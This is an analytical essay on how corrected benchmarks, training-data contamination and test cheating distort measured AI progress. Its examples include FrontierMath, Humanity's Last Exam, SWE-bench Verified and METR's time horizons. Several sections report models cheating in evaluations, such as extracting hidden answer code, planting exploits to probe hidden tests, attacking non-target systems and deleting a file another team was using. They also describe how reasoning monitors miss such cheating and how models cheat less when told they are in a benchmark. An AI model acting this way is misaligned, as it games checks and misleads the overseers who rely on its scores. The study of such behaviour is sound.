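The corrections also helped some models more than others. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five models that gained credit for answers they had already given. The other had a faulty problem statement, so Epoch AI retested models on it, but only those that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. If such fixes mostly raise the scores of the strongest recent models, they make the trend steeper as well as higher.

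Failed test runs can distort scores, just as faulty questions can. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4, technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and most of these counted as wrong answers. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. Its score could have been as high as 19% if it had also solved the eight affected problems.

Conclusions about what models could not do are the most vulnerable to the revision. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems in the private part of Tiers 1–3 had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. Epoch estimated that further runs would raise this to at most 70%, set aside another 10% of the problems as possibly faulty, and concluded that about 20% were likely out of reach.

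About 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 turned out to need correction or removal, so errors could account for all of the unsolved 30%. Epoch AI later left the other 57% unchanged, which is also the share mentioned above. The match may be a coincidence, because models could have solved some faulty problems and failed some sound ones. But the analysis no longer supports the claim that a fifth of the problems were too hard for the models of 2025. The analysis also cited a projection that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Scores could not have reached that level on version 1 if the faulty problems were unsolvable.

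Charts based on version 1 are still reasonable evidence of how models ranked and when one overtook another, but poor evidence of what share of such problems models could solve or how many points they gained each year. A capability index that included the old scores needs a new estimate of the test's difficulty, and possibly of its discrimination. The worst option is to plot old and new scores on one line, which would show a jump in June 2026 even if no developer had released anything.

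### Two revisions of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam had a similar problem. *HLE-Verified*, a revised version with corrected questions and answers, reports that seven models' scores rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points. The gains were 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If scores on the other questions barely changed, the faulty ones made up roughly a sixth to a third of the test.

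Correcting these errors can raise scores too much if reviewers mainly fix the ones that count against models. Reviewers have reason to look hardest at questions that strong models get "wrong", since a confident model's disagreement with the official answer may point to an error. They have less reason to check questions where models match the official answer, though that answer can be wrong too. Reviewing a random sample of questions without seeing any model's answers would show how large this bias is.

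The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, also produced a more selective, refined version called HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions instead of 2,500. Artificial Analysis lists 500 of them as reasoning and 500 as knowledge. When it announced its new index in October 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond.

The HLE-Diamond score can't extend the trend on the original exam, where scores rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025. Removing faulty questions raises scores, removing easy ones lowers them, and changing the balance between reasoning and knowledge could do either. Running a few of the 2025 models on HLE-Diamond would show how much of the apparent rise comes from the change of questions. It would take less work for researchers who still have those models' answers to the original exam to rescore them on the questions that both versions share.

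### What harder tests cost

Harder questions take longer to write and check, so the newest tests tend to be small. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam and competed for a prize pool of $500,000, or $200 per final question. Gabor notes in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that human reviewers spent an average of three hours checking each task in Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work in a computer's command line. Epoch AI has since started a benchmark auditing initiative, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

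Small tests give noisy scores. The table shows the standard error for a model that gets half the questions right, treating the questions as a random sample of similar ones:

| Test | Scored questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1.0 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, version 2, private problems | 285 | 3.0 points |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 6.1 points |
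| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2, private problems | 41 | 7.8 points |
| First Proof, second batch | 10 | 15.8 points |

First Proof asks models to solve research problems in mathematics. The best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems in the test's second batch right, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. One disputed proof moves the score by 10 percentage points, which is as much as many models gain from one release to the next. A test like this can show that AI has begun to do research mathematics, but it can't measure precisely how fast AI is improving.

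Tests made of unsolved problems take less work to build, because nobody has to write an answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom chose their 68 from 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and models have to submit proofs or disproofs that the proof assistant Lean can check. But nobody knows how many of the problems a better model could solve, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may also learn it from their training data.

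Very hard tests also have a floor. On 68 problems of difficulty 6, the five models from the first example would solve an average of 0.2, 0.5, 1.2, 3.2 and 8.1. The first two would probably score zero, so a chart would show no progress between them, even though the second is as far ahead of the first in ability as the fifth is of the fourth.

Running such a test can cost more than an independent group can easily afford. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each model $300 per problem, or up to $20,400 for the full set. Testing 20 older models would cost up to $408,000, and most of the scores would be zero. Researchers have little reason to pay for that, so trends on the hardest tests usually begin with models that were new when those tests came out. The record for earlier years depends on cheaper short-answer tests, many of which are now saturated.

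## How are contaminated scores and cheating handled?

A model that saw a test's questions during training can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI estimated how much this had inflated scores on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones on human success rate, number of steps and size of the answers. No model could have trained on the new problems, so a lower score on them suggested that a model had learned something specific to the old test.

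Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points. Some model families did worse at almost every size, while most leading models' scores barely changed. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.6.

Random variation alone can produce a gap of about 3 points in either direction for a model that scores about 80% on both tests. GSM1k could therefore reveal heavy score inflation, but it could not rule out inflation of a point or two among the best models.

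### Leaked questions and training to the test

The simplest leak is an exact copy of the test's questions or answers in the training data. Developers can search their data for long matching strings, and test authors can add a "canary string", a unique marker that developers can use to find the file and filter it out. Outsiders rarely have the data, so they check whether a model can recite the test. If it can, it saw the text, but failing to recite it is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a model may have learned from a text without being able to repeat it.

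Matching strings also misses paraphrases. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4, and the usual search for overlapping text would not have caught the rewording. A newly written counterpart to a test, such as GSM1k, can catch this kind of leak because it doesn't require access to the training data.

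A twin is much less useful against training aimed at a test's style. A developer can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark without including any of its questions, and the model will also do well on the twin because the twin copies the style. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's chart was vulnerable to this in 2025, when the best models had time horizons between one and four hours and only 14 of METR's tasks were that long. A model trained on similar topics could have changed its position on the chart by succeeding at a few more of those tasks.

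Whether this counts as inflation depends on what the score is for. If the training makes a model better at short programming puzzles, a higher score on such puzzles is accurate, but it may exaggerate the model's progress at programming in general. Detecting this exaggeration requires a different kind of test. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI agent working on a small set of real software tasks often wrote code that passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. The tests may have missed much of what reviewers want, so this result doesn't prove that anyone trained the model to satisfy tests.

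### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is the most prominent benchmark to lose a developer's support over contamination. Its 500 problems come from issues in 12 open-source Python projects, and a model has to write a fix for each without seeing the tests that check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

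Some benchmark problems are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct fixes because they required details that the problem never mentioned. If those 82 problems cannot be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

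The other reason is that models seemed to have such knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem statement did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software being fixed, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then looked for leaks more systematically. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the description, the official fix and the tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns each. Another model judged how much each of the three revealed, and a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given away the answer in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced official fixes or exact details of the problem statements for some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only its ID number.

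This is strong evidence that the models had seen parts of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it. OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems each model could recall. As a rough sense of scale, the 31 near-impossible problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the successes on those problems may have been lucky guesses, and earlier models may have recalled fixes too. But memory could also have helped with problems that had no flaws.

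OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development. That goes further than its published evidence, which is still enough to show that a six-point gain can't be interpreted. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same probing found rarer and milder leaks and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Cheating during the test

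A model can also score without solving the task, by finding the answer during the test or exploiting the scoring program. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside a task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. In July 2026, AISI reported on cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters. All five models cheated in some runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Models searched the internet for existing solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the test software for leaked answers.

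AISI used another language model to check each run's reasoning and actions for cheating. It adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it against cases people had found by hand. Because the monitor can still miss cheating, AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

Asking a model about its conduct is a poor way to detect cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when asked afterward, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's reasoning is more useful. METR's 2025 report says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. In a separate METR experiment, models that had to reason in order to use a planted clue almost always revealed enough for a monitor to notice. Monitoring reasoning is less effective when a shortcut takes no reasoning to use.

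Human reviewers can also miss cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post about a few days of tests, discusses some flagged runs by Claude Fable 5.2 that its author at first mistook for false alarms. When the author looked more closely, the model's descriptions of its solutions did not match the numbers in its code.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable exploits in a set of command-line tasks so that a program, rather than reviewers, can identify every use of them. This allows fair comparisons between models on the planted exploits, but a model that finds an unplanned one can still go unnoticed.

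Measured cheating rates don't transfer well from one test to another. When peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behavior, its cheating rate in one environment fell from 34% to 7%. The same line only lowered Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to look at. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Agents that share a record of earlier attempts therefore can't count as independent trials. METR's runs are separate, so they avoid this problem.

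### What a dataset can do with a suspect score

Keeping every score is the simplest policy, and it preserves the full series. But if newer models were trained on more of the test, the trend will be too steep. Flagging suspect scores also preserves the series, and it lets readers fit the trend with and without them. However, models that get more scrutiny will be flagged more often, so an unflagged score isn't necessarily clean.

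Dropping the test treats every model alike but removes a link between old and new models. Dropping the affected models makes sense when there are only a few. On SWE-bench Verified, doing so would have removed all three models that OpenAI probed.

Researchers can also test each model only on questions written after its training ended. This keeps the test questions out of the training data but leaves the newest models with the fewest questions. If a benchmark adds 20 questions a month, a model that finished training six months ago has 120 eligible questions, while one that finished a month ago has 20. At a score of 50%, their standard errors are about 4.6 and 11 points. The questions for different models may also differ in difficulty, and the method depends on developers reporting accurately when training ended.

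The remaining option is to estimate a correction. If a share c of the questions leaked, the model solves all of those, and the rest are equally hard, then

observed score = c + (1 − c) × true score

An observed score of 80% implies a true score of 78% if a tenth of the questions leaked, 75% if a fifth did and 67% if two fifths did. Outsiders seldom know what share of the questions leaked, so it is usually better to base the correction on the difference between scores on the original test and on a new, closely matched one, although this difference includes the random error of both tests.

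Dropping suspect scores can change a trend when their inflation changes over time. Suppose that an index averages four tests, that models improve by 10 points a year on three of them, and that leaks inflate scores on the fourth. If that inflation grows from 0 to 8 to 16 points in successive years, it adds 0, 2 and 4 points to the average, which makes the trend steeper. If it is always 8 points, it adds the same 2 points to each year's average and doesn't affect the slope.

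| Year | All tests, growing leak | All tests, constant leak | Suspect test dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 132 | 130 |
| 1 | 142 | 142 | 140 |
| 2 | 154 | 152 | 150 |
| Growth per year | 12 | 10 | 10 |

If the leak grows over time, dropping the test lowers the last point by 4 and leaves the first unchanged, so the slope falls from 12 to 10. If the leak is constant, dropping the test lowers every point by 2 and the slope stays the same.

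The first column would look the same if nothing had leaked and models had really improved faster on the fourth test, perhaps because it covers coding. In that case, dropping the test would remove real progress. A flatter trend afterward isn't evidence of contamination, so researchers need separate evidence, such as results on a new, comparable test or models reciting the original test's answers.

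### How METR treats runs with cheating

METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much can depend on that rule (METR, 2026). The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

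| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Opus 4.6 had joined METR's chart four months earlier with a horizon of about 12 hours. Comparing the two models would therefore show either no growth in four months or at least 4.5 doublings.

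Counting cheats as failures is the best default for a record of what models have demonstrated, because a cheating run doesn't show that the model could do the task. But it can understate ability, since a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting cheats as successes measures how well the model beats the scoring program. Discarding them can skew the remaining runs toward easier tasks, because models may cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise solve. In this case, discarding also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

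METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It regards results above 16 hours on this set of tasks as unreliable, and only the first number is below that. To judge the model's risk, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This is reasonable for a risk assessment, but an estimate based partly on the trend can't also be used as evidence for the trend.

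A better solution is to close the loophole and rerun the task. METR thinks a test's prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may also help. Old models need to be rerun on the repaired tasks too, or the repair itself could distort the trend.

### One rule, unequal effects

The same rule penalizes some developers much more than others, because their models cheat at very different rates. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%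 and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

Suppose that two models would each solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks honestly, but that one cheats in 0.8% of runs and the other in 62.8%. If cheating is unrelated to difficulty and always fools the scoring program, the three rules give these scores:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Model that cheats in 0.8% of runs | Model that cheats in 62.8% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 59.5% | 22.3% |
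| discard | 60% | 60% |
| count as successes | 60.3% | 85.1% |

The models are equally capable, but one scores 37 points higher under the first rule and the other scores 25 points higher under the last. Discarding gives the right answer here only because the example assumes that each model cheats as often on easy tasks as on hard ones.

Counting cheats as failures can also distort the trend across one developer's models. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and the later Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. Under the same assumptions, if both models succeeded in 60% of their honest runs, the score would rise from 51.5% to 57.5%. That six-point gain would look like progress in ability, even though only the cheating rate had changed.

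Gray Swan's percentages are unsuitable for correcting other benchmarks because its scenarios cover misconduct that an ordinary capability test might not record. In one, an agent freed storage space by deleting a file that another team was still using. The estimates are also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The same model cheated in about 30% of runs on the benchmark that peralice used. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

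### Does contamination change the trend or only the level?

A common reply is that contamination raises scores without changing how fast they grow. This is true if it inflates the scores of every generation of models by about the same amount. GSM1k gives this reply some support, since the strongest models of 2024 showed little inflation. The Rosetta Stone paper also supports it, having found no clear sign of tuning to popular tests. Even if the small difference it measured were real and had built up over two years, it would explain only about a tenth of the ability that leading models gained each year.

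When a test leaks matters more for the trend in scores than how much of it leaks. Only models trained after a test's questions and answers became public can have seen them, so a trend that spans the publication date will be too steep. SWE-bench is less clear because its official fixes were already public when it came out in 2023. Its early scores may have been inflated too, which would make the effect on the trend smaller.

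Inflated scores distort estimates of progress most over short periods and near a benchmark's ceiling. If only the latest SWE-bench Verified score were inflated by 6 points, the error would be as large as half a year of measured progress. The same error would matter much less over several years.

Cheating can noticeably change the estimated trend, even over long periods. Suppose that time horizons double every seven months for seven years, or 12 times. METR's lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 4.6 doublings. Adding that many doublings to the last model's time horizon would cut the doubling time calculated from the first and last models to 5.1 months. A line fitted to many models would change less, unless several recent ones had the same problem.

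Zhu removed six possibly contaminated benchmarks, which barely changed the ranking of models but slowed the estimated fall in prices. That slowdown could easily have been chance, so it is weak evidence that contamination distorted the price trend. But a stable ranking doesn't rule out such a distortion.

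## How far does METR's time-horizon trend move when its choices change?

METR's published doubling times for the time horizon range from about three months to about seven, depending mainly on the year the trend starts and the tasks in the test. Other choices can nearly halve the newest model's time horizon but change the doubling time much less.

### From test runs to a time horizon

Once METR has timed people on its tasks and run a model on each task several times, it fits the logistic curve σ to the results:

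p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The formula means that the odds of success are (h/t)^β. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the original tasks converts to about 0.87 in natural logarithms. A model with this slope and a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would have a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be 60 × (1/4)^(1/0.87), or about 12 minutes. With a slope of 2 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

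Two numbers determine the whole curve, so results on long tasks affect estimates for short ones. METR notes that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model does better on tasks it usually fails, because the extra successes flatten the curve. In another example, from *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of those that take two to four. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though it solved more than half of the tasks in the range just above that.

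METR fits each model separately and gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 has as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

Repeated attempts at one task also add less information than attempts at different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt for about 60% of tasks, but the actual share was 83%. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so extra runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks.

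### What each revision changed

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR tested more models on the same 170 tasks during 2025, which hardly changed the long-run doubling time. By the end of the year it was 196 days, which METR still called seven months, although it is closer to six and a half.

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human time of another 53. Many of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR re-measured 14 of its 33 models and published these doubling times, with 95% confidence intervals where it gave them:

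| Models released | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The starting year affects the doubling time more than the task suite does. On version 1.1, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half, while switching suites cuts it by about a fifth for either of the later starting years.

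METR's doubling time fell from "seven months" in 2025 to "131 days" in early 2026 because of changes in method, so the drop doesn't show that new models sped up the trend. About 30 of the 65 days between 196 and 131 come from leaving out models released before 2023, and the other 35 or so come from the new version of the test.

Two models that were in both versions show how the tasks had this effect. The new version lowered the time horizon of the March 2023 GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320. The doubling time calculated from those two models alone falls from 172 days to 151, and none of that drop comes from adding new models. The other 14 of the 35 days may come from models released between those two, such as GPT-5, whose time horizon rose 55%, and may also reflect the cut in record-setting models from 17 to 11.

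METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed. On the original tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered GPT-4o's from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. On the new tasks, METR ran three models on both systems, and each model's horizon was almost the same on both. These results support METR's conclusion that the software explained a fairly small part of the revision.

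The new doubling time since 2023 is inside the old confidence interval, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite came from the original one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

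In March 2026, METR corrected its fitting error, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve a little too shallow. According to METR, removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The corrected horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is 7.7 doublings in just under three years, or one every 138 days. If the Opus 4.6 horizon were still 25% too high, the doubling time would be 132 days. The correction therefore changed the doubling time by only about 4%, much less than it changed the horizons of some individual models.

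With the longer tasks added in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). This is between January's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it alone doesn't show that the pace of progress changed during the year.

The new horizons also cannot simply extend the old series. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the old tasks. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier would have reached about 68 hours nine months later, in November. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks by then, and joining the two results would give a doubling time of nearly eight months. The new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, or the 12-hour figure may have been too high. Running Opus 4.6 on both sets of tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

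Press reports often leave out the trend's starting year. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, said that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original headline figure was seven months, and four months is closer to the trend since 2023.

### Changing one choice at a time

Alexander Barry published a sensitivity analysis through METR in March 2026. Most of its examples use Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time. That left the fewest tasks long enough to show where the model's success rate dropped, so its estimate depended most on the assumptions.

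| Choice or source of error | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | often a factor of 2 in either direction | also large |
| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower for recent models | up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | usually within 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min | lower for most recent models |
| Noise in human times | perhaps 30% lower for frontier models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible | perhaps 20% higher, with anything from 0% to 50% possible |
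| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models | little change |

The task mix matters most. The suite has only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and the tasks also differ in topic and messiness. If the tasks of a certain length happen to suit a model, its horizon rises. METR's published confidence intervals account for this, which is the main reason they are so wide, but they don't account for the choices in the other rows.

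#### Curve shape

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models occasionally fail these tasks anyway, and the fitting procedure can account for those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which tends to move the 50% crossing to a longer task length. To show the effect, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

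Barry then tried 11 alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failure on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular curve, and compared them by removing one family of tasks at a time and predicting the model's results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours, which is probably a better estimate than 12, though both are well within METR's interval.

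The 80% horizon is even less certain because it can mean two things. It can be the task length at which a model solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which its average success rate across tasks of that length is 80%. The second is shorter because a few very hard tasks pull the average down. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a reanalysis, put the 80% horizon of what was probably Claude Opus 4.5 at about 110 minutes in the first sense and 5 minutes in the second. METR's figure was 42 minutes. In a reply, METR said its method was closer to the second meaning and that it did not know why Moss's figure was so low.

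Even so, METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates. The choice of success rate therefore affects estimates of what a model can reliably do today much more than estimates of how fast horizons have grown.

#### Private tasks

About 15% of the tasks have public solutions, which a model could have learned in training. Leaving out these tasks cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 had higher success rates than Opus 4.5 on four of the five RE-Bench tasks, with increases from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100%.

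This pattern could suggest contamination, but Barry attributes the drop to the small number of tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The model is also unusually good at optimization tasks, which make up most of RE-Bench. Whatever the cause, a few of the 228 tasks can change the horizon from twelve hours to seven.

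#### Noise in human times

Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be shorter than estimated, because overestimating a task's length can put it among the longest. Frontier models' 50% horizons depend most on those tasks.

Nobody can remove this noise directly, so Barry added more of it and measured how the horizon changed. Extrapolating back to zero noise gave an estimated horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. The method is rough, because adding as much noise as the data probably already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. The adjustment made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

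#### Combined effect

Some of these changes have a larger effect when combined. Using only private tasks and adjusting for noise reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half the published figure and at the lower bound of METR's 95% interval. With that value, and GPT-4 still at 3.5 minutes, the doubling time between the two models rises from 138 to 163 days.

That is an 18% change from an adjustment chosen to affect mainly the last point. A trend line fitted to all the record-setting models would move less. Barry's results suggest that METR's best-known horizons from early 2026 were somewhat too high, but that the trend was still steep.

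### Do longer tasks get steadily harder?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes by instead fitting a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models, that converts human time into difficulty. Outside that stretch, the curve was close to a straight line.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their new method by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. They compared it with the logistic curve with a shared slope, which had predicted best in Barry's tests. Both versions of their method did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual models, the difference was small enough to be chance. For the strongest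 models, the methods gave nearly the same curves, so the recent end of METR's chart depends little on this assumption.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled to fit METR's chart, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than the new time horizons did. They matched better because a model's estimated ability depends on its performance on every task, and the flat stretch covers only some of them.

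METR's trend line is therefore probably a good measure of how ability grew on this task suite, even where its values in minutes are wrong. The critique weakens the evidence for a steady rise from GPT-4 onward less than it weakens specific estimates, such as a horizon of 4 minutes for one model and 15 minutes for another.

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from how AI models performed on them and found a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. It estimated that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is also nearly straight outside the flat stretch, so the two analyses agree over most of the range. *BRIDGE* can extend time horizons to benchmarks without human timings, but it needs some tasks with known human times to set the scale, so errors in those times would carry over to its estimates.

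Neither result guarantees that the relationship holds for tasks longer than those in the data. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten out or climb steeply for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If it flattens out, a small gain in ability would produce a large jump in the time horizon.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that bend it

The most direct test of how errors in human times affect the doubling time is from November 2026. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty through the whole calculation, including the uncertainty from having few attempts and from guessing the times of tasks that no human completed. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling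 time by less than 10%.

The difference follows from the logarithmic scale. If every task length is too long by a factor c, so is every model's horizon, and the number of doublings between any two models is unchanged:

log₂(c × h₂) − log₂(c × h₁) = log₂ h₂ − log₂ h₁

An error that multiplies every task time by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date when models reached a given horizon by about eight months if the doubling time is seven months, and by about four months if it is 3.6 months. METR thinks its task times are probably longer than an expert would need, because its testers knew less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. If the times are too long by about the same factor at every task length, the trend keeps its slope.

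An error bends the trend line if its size varies with task length or test date. One such error would arise if stronger people did the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out and asked METR for the data to check. There is good reason to expect it, because METR averages only the times from successful attempts. If weaker people fail more often on long tasks, the remaining times come disproportionately from stronger people.

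Suppose the testers' speed advantage over an average professional grows by 10% each time a task's length doubles for the average professional. Each doubling then multiplies the recorded time by only 2/1.1, or about 1.82. If recorded horizons double every seven months, horizons measured in the average professional's time would double about every six, so METR's figure would understate the growth. The testers' advantage would be about 2.6 times as large on tasks 1,000 times longer than the shortest ones, which seems possible.

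Overestimates of the longest tasks have the opposite effect. In version 1.1, METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, one fewer than in the original suite, and used estimates for the rest. Suppose errors in these task lengths doubled the newest model's measured horizon and did not affect older models. Over seven years with 12 recorded doublings, the true doubling time would be 7.6 months instead of 7. Over two years with a recorded doubling time of 3.6 months, it would be 4.2 months. Such errors therefore distort a short trend that depends on the suite's longest tasks much more than they distort the long trend.

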